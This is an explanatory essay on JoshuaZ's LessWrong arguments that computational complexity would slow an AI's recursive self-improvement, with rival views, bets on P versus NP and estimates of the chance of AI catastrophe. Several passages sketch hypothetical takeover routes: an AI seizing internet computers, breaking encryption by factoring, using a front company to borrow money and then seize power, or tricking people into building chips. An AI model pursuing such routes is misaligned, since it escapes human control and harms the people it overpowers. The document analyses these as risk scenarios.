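# JoshuaZ on fast AI takeoff and the probability of AI catastrophe

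## What was the FOOM debate, and what was JoshuaZ's part in it?

JoshuaZ is a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. One of the forum's central worries was that an AI might improve itself to overwhelming power before anyone could react. In comments on other people's posts, mainly in 2010 and 2011, JoshuaZ argued that computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve, gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. JoshuaZ did not conclude that AI was safe. The dispute was already about two years old when JoshuaZ joined it.

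The dispute was over FOOM, the forum's slang for an AI going from modest to overwhelming ability within hours, days or weeks. Fast takeoff and hard takeoff are more neutral names for the same thing; a slow takeoff lasts years or decades. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved design to make further improvements. The idea is older than LessWrong. In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread the idea there, quotes the statistician I. J. Good on machines that design better machines. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs.

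LessWrong's reference page *Intelligence explosion* describes one way an intelligence explosion might happen. An AI works out that molecular nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules, would help it most. It first gains access to other computers over the internet. It then uses the extra computing power to search more widely and deeply, and applies what it learns to the nanotechnology.

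### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the Singularity Institute

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated fast AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts, later collected in a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky relied heavily on what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the engineering and start the next rewrite from there, whereas a human engineer with better tools is still the same engineer. Yudkowsky thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over the planet while Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system, did not.

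Hanson had brought up Engelbart first. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He pointed out that Engelbart's team had come closer than anyone to trying this and had displaced almost nobody. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users, so he saw little reason to expect a single AI, or a small team of them, to race ahead of everyone else.

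Nobody has settled this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the feedback loop mathematically and finds that growth towards a vertical asymptote (infinite ability at a finite date) is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about a broader question, since an AI could overwhelm everyone with finite ability, but the result shows how much depends on what each round yields and how long it takes.

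The question also mattered to donors. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, a critical post on LessWrong, SIAI's supporters claimed that an organisation of its size could best prevent a global catastrophe by promoting research on friendly AI (AI with goals that are good for people), working against unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought. The post also attributes to them the claim that donating to SIAI was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk.

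Both claims are much easier to believe if a FOOM is likely. If one AI can pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a week, its goals have to be right before it starts, because nobody gets a second try. A handful of people working on those goals years in advance might then matter enormously. If takeoff instead lasts decades, with many projects of similar strength, people can watch systems misbehave and fix them as they go, and early theoretical work loses much of its special value. During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that let one competitor get far ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky agreed that these help determine "why, how much, what kind of, and how soon" one needs to worry about friendliness. So a good technical reason to expect slow self-improvement would have weakened the case for SIAI without destroying it.

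### P, NP and a delivery van

JoshuaZ's technical reason needs three definitions.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a polynomial in the length of the input. For an input of length n, the running time stays below something like n² or n³ rather than doubling with every added symbol. In the comments under rwallace's *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* (2010), JoshuaZ explained to another reader that a fast test of whether a number p is prime must run in time polynomial in the number of digits of p. A method that tries every possible divisor is far too slow to meet that standard.

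NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast, whether or not it can find them fast. For example, suppose a delivery van must leave a depot, visit 20 addresses and return, and we want to know whether any route is shorter than 100 kilometres. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up 21 distances. But there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 77 years to try them all. With one more address, it would need about 1,600. Modern software uses much faster methods and can easily solve the problem for 20 stops, but no known method handles every possible map in polynomial time.

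This is the travelling salesman problem, and its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists flight scheduling, microchip layout, map colouring and the search for short proofs among them in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, and describes them all as re-encodings of each other. A broader term, NP-hard, covers any problem at least as hard as these. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, and even checking an answer may be difficult, because you still have to rule out a shorter route.

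Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question. Most computer scientists think they differ. JoshuaZ, who described the subject as close to their own professional work, put the probability that they differ at 97%.

### The argument from complexity

JoshuaZ gave the shortest full statement in a comment under *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a post that attacked the FOOM idea on other grounds. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

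1. An AI that wants to improve itself has to do particular engineering jobs, such as designing better circuits and making better use of memory.
2. In their general form these jobs contain NP-hard problems. Circuit design involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, and memory management involves graph colouring.
3. If P differs from NP in a strong sense, those general problems have no fast solution, and a smarter designer cannot find one.
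4. New hardware and software designs may therefore run into diminishing returns quickly, and self-improvement slows down before it amounts to a FOOM.

Graph colouring can be used to find the least memory a program needs. Each dot in a drawing represents a value the program has to keep, and a line joins two dots if the program needs both values at the same moment. Each dot gets a colour, which represents a slot in memory, and joined dots must have different colours. The smallest number of colours that works is the number of slots the program needs. Finding that number is easy for a small drawing, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for large drawings of arbitrary shape.

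The words "in a strong sense" are important because complexity classes describe how running time grows as inputs get longer and ignore constant factors. Even if P differs from NP, the best algorithm for an NP-complete problem could be only slightly slower than polynomial, or its constant factor could be so small that an AI could use it on every input it would ever encounter. JoshuaZ raised the problem of constants in the same comment.

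JoshuaZ's condition went beyond P and NP. It also required strong separations among coNP (problems whose "no" answers are quick to check), PSPACE (problems solvable in a polynomial amount of memory) and EXP (problems solvable in exponential time). Some natural problems do seem to lie outside P and NP. JoshuaZ's example was deciding who wins from a given position in Go, on boards of any size. Another commenter, darius, explained that a winning move has to work against every possible reply, then have a good answer to every reply after that, and so on, so a single list of moves can't prove who wins. Even if all these classes are far apart, JoshuaZ called quick diminishing returns plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling them likely.

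Liron, another commenter in the 2010 thread, wrote that P versus NP "has nothing to do with AI FOOM", because even if NP-complete problems are hard in general, it does not follow that taking over the world is hard. JoshuaZ answered with the two engineering examples. The reply is fair, since the claim was about the work an AI must do to become powerful, but it leaves open how much of that work consists of hard cases of graph colouring. JoshuaZ had already made a concession to someone else on that question.

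### cousin_it's objection

NP-hardness is about worst cases, as the LessWrong commenter cousin_it had pointed out to JoshuaZ in an earlier conversation. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every input to an NP-hard problem, but a method can still be fast on nearly all the inputs anyone cares about. An AI only has to colour the graphs that come from its own programs, and those have regularities it can exploit, much as the houses on a delivery route lie along streets and cluster in towns.

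JoshuaZ called this an "excellent point", and in a note added to the comment that opened the 2010 exchange, conceded that after the talk with cousin_it, the barrier seemed like it might be much smaller than JoshuaZ had estimated.

In 2011, JoshuaZ also gave an argument for the other side in the comments under XiXiDu's post *What To Do*. JoshuaZ wrote that random instances of most NP-complete problems are generally easy. One example was satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Taken in bulk, its hard versions behave much like a restricted version that is in P. An AI allocating its memory might therefore never run into the hard cases. This argument may be a little too generous, because random formulas do give solvers serious trouble near the point where solutions run out. JoshuaZ also noted that there are exceptions where the restricted problem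 might itself be hard. Protein folding was a possible example, since most models of it seem to be at least NP-hard.

A reader in the same thread objected on different grounds, saying that engineers rarely need the best possible answer and are happy with one that is close to it, or just much better than what people had before. JoshuaZ replied that for some problems, especially in graph theory, finding a nearly optimal solution is provably as hard as finding an optimal one.

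That reply is correct for graph colouring in general, but it fails for delivery routes on a flat map, where computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to get within any chosen percentage of the shortest route in polynomial time. The results about near-optimal solutions are about worst cases, so they don't answer cousin_it's objection. An AI whose own programs produce well-behaved graphs can colour them well, even if it would do badly on graphs it never sees. The reply also doesn't address the "much better than before" half of the reader's complaint, which may matter more for a machine that improves itself round by round.

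In the 2011 discussion, JoshuaZ said that a strong form of P ≠ NP would make a FOOM much less likely but not impossible. After cousin_it's objection, "much" looks hard to defend on these grounds alone. The argument still lowers the probability of a FOOM, but nobody has worked out by how much.

### Where the comments are

Three threads hold most of the argument.

- **2010**, under *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. The post claims that each doubling of resources tends to buy about the same gain in ability, which leaves little room for a FOOM. JoshuaZ partly took the other side here, and argued that better algorithms can achieve what more hardware cannot. An exchange followed with Paul Christiano, another commenter, about how likely P = NP is and what would happen if it were true.
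- **Probably late April 2011**, under *What To Do*. The post discusses an essay of 24 April 2011 in which the mathematical physicist John Baez weighed environmental work against work on friendly AI. JoshuaZ complained that many FOOM stories assume massive gains in software and pay too little attention to complexity, while admitting to a possible bias towards making a neighbouring field feel useful. The longest version of the argument is in this thread.
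- **2011**, under *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*. This has the compact version set out in steps above, with the caveat about constants.

The 2010 comments are more firmly attributed to JoshuaZ than the 2011 ones. A copy of the 2010 thread shows JoshuaZ's name beside the comments. Stored copies of the two 2011 threads omit the names, and the evidence that JoshuaZ wrote those comments is that they repeat the same examples and, in the Baez thread, give the same credit to cousin_it.

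JoshuaZ ended the long comment in the Baez thread by asking whether readers wanted it expanded into a full post, with citations and better organisation. No such post seems to have appeared. JoshuaZ's posts were on other subjects, including the Great Filter (whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation visible across space), a mistaken report of faster-than-light neutrinos, and a drug for progeria, a disease that resembles rapid ageing.

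## Why did JoshuaZ expect self-improvement to be slow?

cousin_it's objection was that an AI may only ever meet easy cases of NP-hard problems. That has no force against a routine that is already about as fast as any routine for its job can be, and JoshuaZ thought much of the software an AI would want to speed up was in that position. An AI that kept rewriting its own code would then soon run out of gains and need better hardware, which is slow to get. JoshuaZ also doubted that adding more researchers would speed up discovery by much.

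### Routines with little left to gain

JoshuaZ gave several examples in the thread under *What To Do*. The simplest was finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly (for 36 and 60 it is 12). JoshuaZ said the known methods are close to the best possible, in both typical and worst cases.

Multiplying long numbers fits JoshuaZ's argument less well. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two numbers with a million digits each need a trillion small multiplications. A method that uses the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies, needs roughly tens of millions of steps. JoshuaZ admitted that this might be an unexpected speed-up of a very old procedure, but thought the transform itself could not be made much faster. That may well be right, though the known proofs of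 a limit on its speed cover only restricted kinds of arithmetic.

JoshuaZ's other main example was the determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. It shows whether a set of linear equations has exactly one solution. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes about n³ steps. JoshuaZ put the best known method at slightly under n^2.4, and pointed out that no method can take fewer than n² steps, because a program has to read all n² entries. The 2.4 comes from Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd's method for multiplying matrices, which has an exponent of 2.376 according to *Fast Matrix Products and Other Amazing Results* (2010).

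JoshuaZ concluded that there was not much room for improvement in matrix multiplication. But for matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.376 is about 32 times n², and most engineers would be delighted with a 32-fold speed-up. JoshuaZ added that most people who have thought about it are confident that n² is out of reach, but many specialists suspect that exponents like 2.01 are possible. There is also room for improvement in practice because, as JoshuaZ noted, the Coppersmith–Winograd method has such large constant factors that nobody uses it. JoshuaZ guessed that it overtakes simpler methods only at around a billion rows.

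People have been wrong about the limits of matrix multiplication before. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in about n^2.807 steps, which shocked everyone, according to *Fast Matrix Products and Other Amazing Results*, because they had assumed the n³ method was optimal. Later progress fits JoshuaZ's view better. In November 2011, about seven months after JoshuaZ's comment, Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent from 2.376 to 2.373, as *Breaking the Coppersmith-Winograd barrier* (2011) reported. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that means about 3% fewer steps, ignoring constants.

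JoshuaZ thought the same pattern held for approximate answers. Suppose a city wants the fewest fire stations that put every house within reach of one. This is a case of the set cover problem. If P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee substantially better results on large inputs than a 1970s approximation method. JoshuaZ took this as a sign that people get close to the limit quickly. For exact answers, JoshuaZ pointed to the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that one version of satisfiability needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If true, it also severely limits how much anyone can speed up graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem.

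### The reply from human skills

The best reply in the 2011 thread apparently came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote often about AI risk. Shulman agreed that some problems already had near-optimal algorithms. But people could still do a huge range of things that machines couldn't, he argued, and nobody had shown that humans were close to the limit of performance at them. Humans were the first species on Earth to reach the level of ability that a civilisation needs, and there was no reason to think that evolution had stopped at the highest level possible. Small gains in such skills can also have disproportionately large effects. Someone who predicts financial markets slightly better than everyone else can reinvest the profits and increase their wealth exponentially.

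JoshuaZ agreed that human mental skills fall short of the best possible, citing Dunbar's number, a rough limit on how many relationships one person can keep up, and people's tendency to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts. But JoshuaZ denied that most of this mattered to a FOOM. An AI that recognised faces faster than people do, with far less computing power, would be "really neat", but it would be no closer to designing a better AI. JoshuaZ also thought the problems that come up in practical work were often NP-hard.

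Face recognition is a convenient example. Programming and mathematical research are also human skills, and they are most of what an AI needs to improve itself.

Another participant, apparently Tim Tyler, thought JoshuaZ was looking at the wrong problems. Tyler saw the central problem of machine intelligence as induction, or predicting what comes next from what came before. Compression can measure this, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Based on the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a sample of Wikipedia, Tyler estimated that a perfect compressor would do about 25% better than the current champion, and expected a larger gap on harder material.

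JoshuaZ answered that a good prediction is of little use if it takes too long to compute. A short formula can define a sequence that no computer could write out. Similarly, an accurate model of how proteins fold doesn't help an AI that lacks the computing power to run it.

The principle is sound, but protein folding was a poor example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many natural proteins without a fast method for the general problem. Natural proteins have regularities that a program can learn, as one would expect from cousin_it's objection.

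### Gwern's case against complexity arguments

The essayist Gwern disputes complexity arguments in general in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He mainly responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that designing minds gets harder so steeply that self-improvement would slow to a stop. Gwern points out that such arguments depend on a chain of premises. The tasks that matter must be hard in the worst case, so that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving those larger problems must bring only slightly larger rewards, and the extra rewards must stay small over time.

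Gwern thinks every step of this argument is weak. For the traveling salesman problem, software has found the exact shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. Constant factors can make one agent orders of magnitude faster than another, even when both face the same computational limits. Small advantages also add up. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the 2016 program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

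This argument is convincing against anyone who thinks complexity will keep AI weak. JoshuaZ made a narrower claim about how fast an AI could improve itself. An AI could be far better than people at chess, logistics and science even if each new version took a year to build. Gwern's most relevant point for JoshuaZ's claim is the simpler one that an AI facing diminishing returns can use more computing power.

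### Chips, factories and idle computers

JoshuaZ largely accepted that point. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, lukeprog (2011) asked LessWrong readers for objections to the idea, and JoshuaZ offered computational complexity. Vladimir_Nesov replied that such limits were irrelevant in practice because, like the physical limits on intelligence, they lay far above anything humans could do. JoshuaZ thought this was a bad comparison because the energy efficiency of computers could keep improving at its usual rate for about forty years before physics stopped it, whereas the conjectured limits on algorithms were much more severe. But JoshuaZ said these algorithmic limits mattered mainly to an AI that improved only its software, and would probably matter little to one that could build new physical systems. This comment carries JoshuaZ's name, so it is firmer evidence of the view than the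 unsigned copy of the April thread.

In April JoshuaZ had explained why building those systems would be slow. An AI would have to improve its chips as well as its code, unless perhaps it ran on a quantum computer. To improve its chips, it would need either molecular nanotechnology or many cooperative people who gave it access to chip and circuit board factories. JoshuaZ also expected each improvement to the same type of hardware to yield less than the one before, partly because chip design itself involves hard computational problems.

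XiXiDu made a related argument in *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* (also titled *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*). An AI that needed chips would have to buy shares in chip makers or trick people into building things for it. It would have to do this with the intelligence it already had, because the smarter version couldn't exist until the chips arrived. One reader replied that the AI could set up a front company with a convincing business plan and borrow the money, then either repay the loan after improving itself or seize power instead.

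That gets around the money problem but not the delay. A new chip factory takes years to build, however clever the borrower is. If a FOOM needs new factories, it won't happen in hours or weeks.

Tyler answered that it doesn't need them, because the world already had more hardware than anyone knew how to use. Existing computing power that better software could suddenly put to use is called a hardware overhang. JoshuaZ took Tyler to mean the idle time of other people's computers, and said that most of it would be out of an AI's reach "unless something has already gone drastically wrong". But JoshuaZ conceded that an AI that did get control of a large fraction of the computers on the internet would probably become very powerful quickly, whatever is true in complexity theory.

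Tyler pointed out that Google had persuaded quite a few people to donate spare computing time, and suggested that an AI could find a better way to attract donors. JoshuaZ didn't rule that out. But if a FOOM requires the AI to get control of all those machines first, that adds another step that can fail, which should lower the estimated probability of a FOOM.

It should, but only to the extent that the step is hard, and JoshuaZ didn't estimate how hard it is. This answer also doesn't address a possible overhang. If an AI's first version uses its developer's computers inefficiently, a more efficient version could do far more on the same machines, without breaking into anything. Whether such savings exist again depends on the software, and the near-optimal routines in JoshuaZ's examples are only a small part of what an AI runs.

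### Fifty years of research in an afternoon

Shulman also argued that self-improvement could be fast because AI research was then only about half a million hours old. A few thousand people had done most of it, and they also had to eat, sleep and learn what others already knew. Computer elements can operate about a million times faster than human brains, so an AI with a large, fast hardware base and a grasp of AI theory might match the field's whole history in hours or weeks. Half a million hours would shrink to half an hour at a millionfold speed-up, or to about three weeks at a thousandfold.

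JoshuaZ replied that all this thinking might achieve very little. The AI might spend the equivalent of thousands of hours on factoring, the problem of splitting a large number into primes, and produce only a very difficult proof that the existing methods were about as good as possible. Shulman accepted that this would happen with some problems, but saw no reason to expect it with most of the important ones.

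Shulman's calculation applied only to discoveries that had been waiting for people to think, not for faster chips, and neither of them pursued this condition. Since then AI has depended heavily on large training runs, and an AI that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for those to finish. This is the kind of delay that matters in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. For growth to run away on a fixed stock of chips, better software would have to keep shortening the runs. The delay doesn't exclude a FOOM, but it is a better reason to expect slow self-improvement than any argument about greatest common divisors.

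### Does discovery speed up or slow down?

JoshuaZ's remaining argument was that science in general shows clear diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries are made first. In the thread under *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, another reader said that progress feeds on itself and speeds up as the number of scientists grows. JoshuaZ wrote that some single universities now have more scientists than the world had at any time in the 19th century, yet nobody keeps coming up with ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. The other reader answered that society still pays large numbers of scientists good salaries, so there must be important things left to find.

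Both could be right. If a hundred times as many scientists make only ten times as many discoveries, each scientist achieves less, but science as a whole still moves ten times faster. An AI that can copy itself could add researchers much faster than universities can.

antigonus, a commenter under lukeprog's post, stated the underlying question more exactly. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, perhaps in time, for a mind of intelligence x to build one of intelligence y. An intelligence explosion requires f(x, x+1) to fall fairly quickly as x rises, so that each step up is easier than the one before. It isn't enough for smarter minds to be better designers, because the next design may be harder by more than the designer has improved. In these terms, JoshuaZ's remark about easy discoveries is a reason to think that f(x, x+1) might rise.

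In December 2011 JoshuaZ offered a model of invention that goes the other way. Think of each attempt at an invention as the flip of a very unfair coin. After k successes, the chance that the next flip succeeds is (1+k)/(10^5+k), so every invention makes the next one more likely. The average wait is one divided by that chance:

| Successes so far (k) | Average wait for the next | Average flips to get this far |
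|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 9 | about 10,000 | about 283,000 |
| 99 | about 1,000 | about 518,000 |
| 999 | about 100 | about 749,000 |

In JoshuaZ's coin model, inventions come slowly at first because there are no earlier ones to build on, and they speed up as these accumulate, even though the person flipping the coin never gets any cleverer. The very long time that people with modern brains lived with few inventions is therefore weak evidence that humans are only just clever enough to build a civilisation, or that a slightly cleverer machine would do enormously better. Shulman's point about the first species to reach civilisation needs other support.

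The coin is a strange choice of argument for slow takeoff, though, because progress in the model accelerates. Each tenfold increase in the number of inventions takes about 230,000 flips, which is exponential growth. This growth levels off only after about 100,000 successes, when roughly every second flip succeeds. The model also leaves out the rising difficulty that JoshuaZ stressed in the argument about scientists. And it counts flips rather than years, so a tenfold increase could take 230,000 years at one flip a year or less than three days at one flip a second.

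## How likely did JoshuaZ think FOOM and AI catastrophe were?

The coin model does not include a probability of FOOM. JoshuaZ came closest to giving one in November 2010, in the comments on *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* (also known as *The Curve of Capability*). JoshuaZ wrote that most of the probability of an AI going FOOM lay in one case, practical P = NP, where P equals NP and NP-complete problems have an algorithm fast enough to use.

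### RSA-129 and the power of a better algorithm

JoshuaZ brought up RSA-129 to argue against the rule about doublings that rwallace had proposed in the post. RSA-129 is a 129-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and its makers published it in 1977 as a challenge to find those primes. Much encryption relies on this kind of problem being hard.

JoshuaZ cited a classic estimate that factoring the number would take about 10^15 years at one arithmetic operation per nanosecond, and said it would take at least hundreds of years even if computers kept improving at their usual rate. That second figure looks too high, because fifty doublings in speed would cut 10^15 years to about one, and at one doubling every two years they would take a century. But volunteers factored the number in 1994, after only 17 years, using the quadratic sieve, a newer method whose running time grows more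 slowly than exponentially with the number of digits. They also used about 1,600 computers, but that provides only about eleven of the fifty doublings.

JoshuaZ thought an AI that was a very good mathematician might find many algorithms like this and plausibly go FOOM. If it had internet access and a practical polynomial-time method for factoring, it would soon control much of the internet.

rwallace replied with a general version of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer gains when one part of a job gets faster. If a step makes up 5% of a job, then even an infinite speed-up of that step improves the whole job by only about 5%. Another commenter, Jordan, said that applied mathematics was full of breakthroughs that had sped up the major part of a problem. rwallace answered that any such problem is itself a small part of some bigger one. JoshuaZ's reply was that sometimes the algorithm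 is the entire problem, as with factoring.

JoshuaZ is right about factoring, but rwallace makes a good point about self-improvement, which has many steps. Suppose the work has 20 equally long steps, and an AI makes 19 of them instantaneous. The whole job is then 20 times faster, and can't get any faster until the AI improves the last step. Twenty times is still a lot, so Amdahl's law limits what any one breakthrough can do but doesn't show that a series of them must be slow.

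rwallace made one exception. A proof of P = NP that came with a usable method would apply so widely that it would invalidate the argument from the curve of capability, though an AI would still have other difficulties to overcome before a FOOM. JoshuaZ listed some of the things an AI could do with practical P = NP. It could break most modern encryption and take over large numbers of computers, design better circuits for itself, and work out how proteins fold much more easily. Power stations, dams and satellites would be far more vulnerable to it.

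### From the odds to a probability of FOOM

JoshuaZ gave three probabilities for P versus NP:

- about 1% that P = NP and that mathematicians can prove it from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory
- about 2% that ZFC cannot settle the question either way
- 97% that P differs from NP

JoshuaZ had recently raised the 2% from a much smaller number. When another commenter, Douglas_Knight, asked what it covered, JoshuaZ explained that most of it covered the case where NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm but nobody can prove this in ZFC. Only a tiny part covered the case where such an algorithm exists but nobody can prove that it runs in polynomial time. So JoshuaZ's total probability that P equals NP was slightly above 1%.

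JoshuaZ's two statements together imply that the probability of a FOOM is below about 2%, because more than half of it lies in worlds that have a probability of about 1%. JoshuaZ did not give this figure. The ceiling should be lower, because some of that 1% covers algorithms too slow to use, and an AI with a fast one might still fail to go FOOM. If half of the 1% is practical and half of the practical cases lead to a FOOM, the ceiling is 0.5%.

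However, JoshuaZ undermined the inference by editing the comment to concede cousin_it's objection. The ceiling depends on P ≠ NP being an enormous barrier. For most of the probability of a FOOM to lie in the 1% case, the chance of a FOOM in the other cases has to be below about 1%. The table below shows what happens if that chance is higher, under the generous assumption that practical P = NP has a probability of 1% and always leads to a FOOM.

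| Chance of FOOM without practical P = NP | Overall chance of FOOM | Share that comes from practical P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 17% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 5% |

So if JoshuaZ concedes even a little to cousin_it, the claim about where most of the probability lies no longer holds. JoshuaZ kept that claim when editing the comment, and didn't say how much the edit changed the overall number. The factoring example has a similar problem. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, so it could be easy even if P differs from NP, and an AI that took over the internet by factoring wouldn't need P = NP. The under-2% figure is best read as what the first version of JoshuaZ's comment implied, not as JoshuaZ's considered estimate.

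It also puts no upper limit on the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss caused by AI, because a catastrophe can happen without a FOOM. Suppose a FOOM has a 2% chance of happening and would always end in disaster, while a slower takeoff has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The total chance of disaster is then about 12%, and most of it comes from the slower takeoff.

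### The dispute with Paul Christiano

JoshuaZ said that a proof of P ≠ NP would let us "breathe much more easily". Christiano replied that anyone who thought FOOM was about as likely as P = NP should be breathing easily already. He thought P = NP would be extraordinarily surprising, and said he would bet his life against a dollar on P ≠ NP. JoshuaZ asked whether that meant he put the probability of P = NP below one in a million, and whether he wanted to make an actual bet. Christiano estimated the probability at around one in a million.

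They disagreed more deeply about what happens if P differs from NP. Christiano didn't think this made a FOOM difficult. He thought the important question was how likely people were to stumble on an AI capable of a FOOM, and that it wasn't even worth debating whether one could exist on the computers of the day. He gave no probability for people stumbling on one, but his view places the danger in the case JoshuaZ had considered 97% likely. As the table shows, this disagreement affects the probability of a FOOM far more than the one about P = NP.

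Christiano also thought that a fast method for satisfiability, running in perhaps n² steps, would let a smart person go FOOM within weeks. JoshuaZ said "Absolutely not", because people can't consciously redesign their own minds and are bad even at multiplying small numbers. Christiano explained that he meant someone who used the algorithm to gain power over society, for example by searching for a short program that does some desired thing. JoshuaZ objected that no algorithm can answer general questions about what programs do. That is true, but Christiano only needs answers to more limited questions. A fast satisfiability method could determine, for example, whether some program of at most 1,000 symbols gives the right answers on a list of tests within a million steps. JoshuaZ had a better objection, which was that many uses of the algorithm would last only as long as its owner kept it secret.

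Christiano then proposed terms for a bet. If mathematicians accepted a proof that P ≠ NP, JoshuaZ would have a one-in-a-million chance of having to pay $10,000, an expected payment of one cent. If someone found an algorithm that provably solved 3SAT, an NP-complete version of satisfiability, in about n⁴ steps or fewer for n variables, Christiano would pay $1,000,000.

Let p be the probability that the algorithm turns up, and suppose that one of the two events eventually happens. On average, JoshuaZ then wins p × $1,000,000 and pays (1 − p) × $0.01. These amounts are equal when p is about one in 10^8, and the bet favours JoshuaZ if p is higher. Christiano's estimate of one in a million is a hundred times that break-even probability. If his estimate applied to the n⁴ algorithm, he was offering to lose about a dollar on average for the chance to win a cent. But an algorithm that fast is less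 likely than P = NP itself, and Christiano added that he would probably stop caring about the million dollars if one appeared.

JoshuaZ couldn't cover the larger stake and instead proposed paying $1,000 with a probability of one in 100,000, which also has an expected value of one cent. JoshuaZ also found n⁴ too strict, since the best known methods for many problems in P are slower than that. The AKS test for whether a number is prime, for example, takes about n⁶ steps. JoshuaZ later posted a reminder that the bet was on if Christiano accepted n⁷, but the bet doesn't seem to have gone ahead.

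On JoshuaZ's own odds, the exponent shouldn't have mattered to the bet. Even if only one in a thousand of the worlds where P = NP had an n⁴ algorithm, p would be one in 100,000, a thousand times the break-even point. But the exponent matters a great deal to a FOOM. With 1,000 variables and a billion steps a second, an n⁴ algorithm takes about 17 minutes and an n⁷ algorithm about 32,000 years. An algorithm could win JoshuaZ the million dollars and still be too slow for an AI to use, which is another reason to put the probability of practical P = NP well below 1%.

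Christiano later admitted that he had been overconfident. He had considered only the ways he could be wrong if his general understanding of mathematics and computer science was right. He now thought most of the chance of error came from the possibility that he and most computer scientists were "completely off base", which was unlikely but probably not as unlikely as one in a million. This brought him closer to JoshuaZ's view on P = NP but did not change his own view of FOOM.

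### What a proof would change

P versus NP is still open. One difficulty is that complexity theorists have proved that three broad families of argument, called relativizing, natural and algebrizing proofs, can't show that P and NP differ. A relativizing argument, for example, would still work if every computer could also look up the answers to any fixed set of questions in one step. P would equal NP for some sets of questions but not for others, so no relativizing argument can settle the matter. The result about natural proofs assumes that some kinds of cryptography are secure, which is unproved.

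The proof that was supposed to reassure JoshuaZ would rule out only the 1% case. The problems an AI faces in practice could still be easy.

### AI catastrophe and the Great Filter

JoshuaZ doesn't appear to have given a numerical probability for AI catastrophe itself. The closest is a discussion of whether AI could be the Great Filter. In *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter* (2015), JoshuaZ considered candidates such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and asked whether telescopes could reveal that any of them had destroyed other civilisations.

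JoshuaZ thought AI was unlikely to be the Great Filter. An AI that took over its home planet would probably try to control all the resources it could reach, and if it spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, we would notice. An AI that expanded at more than 99% of that speed might arrive before we saw it coming, but JoshuaZ doubted this was practical, because the AI would collide with gas and dust and would have to slow down to use each star system. Some AIs might expand stealthily instead, but JoshuaZ didn't expect all of them to prefer stealth to speed, and thought collisions between stealthy ones would be violent enough to see.

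How much this argument about the empty sky bears on our own risk depends on how many civilisations have got as far as we have. If 100 had done so within view, each with a 10% chance of producing an AI that spread visibly, the chance of seeing no such AI would be only about 1 in 38,000. An empty sky would then be strong evidence that such AIs are rare. If there were no other civilisations, it would not be evidence about AI at all. JoshuaZ likewise argued that any discovery that puts more of the filter in our past, such as evidence that life rarely begins, makes AI a larger share of the total risk we should expect. JoshuaZ added that AI remained a concern for anyone with other grounds for expecting a catastrophe.

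The argument also applies only to AIs that spread, because one that killed its makers and then broke down would leave nothing a telescope could detect.

Other people have given numbers. In the 2011 discussion that followed Baez's essay, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out at "easily larger than 10%". He said that if the odds were below 1%, he would set AI aside until people had dealt with more realistic risks.

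Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are less worried. In *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, will_aldred (2024) asked them whether humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In late October 2025, the forecast from 142 people was 2%. These forecasters are a self-selected crowd, not a panel of experts, and they can't collect points for correctly predicting extinction because they would be dead.

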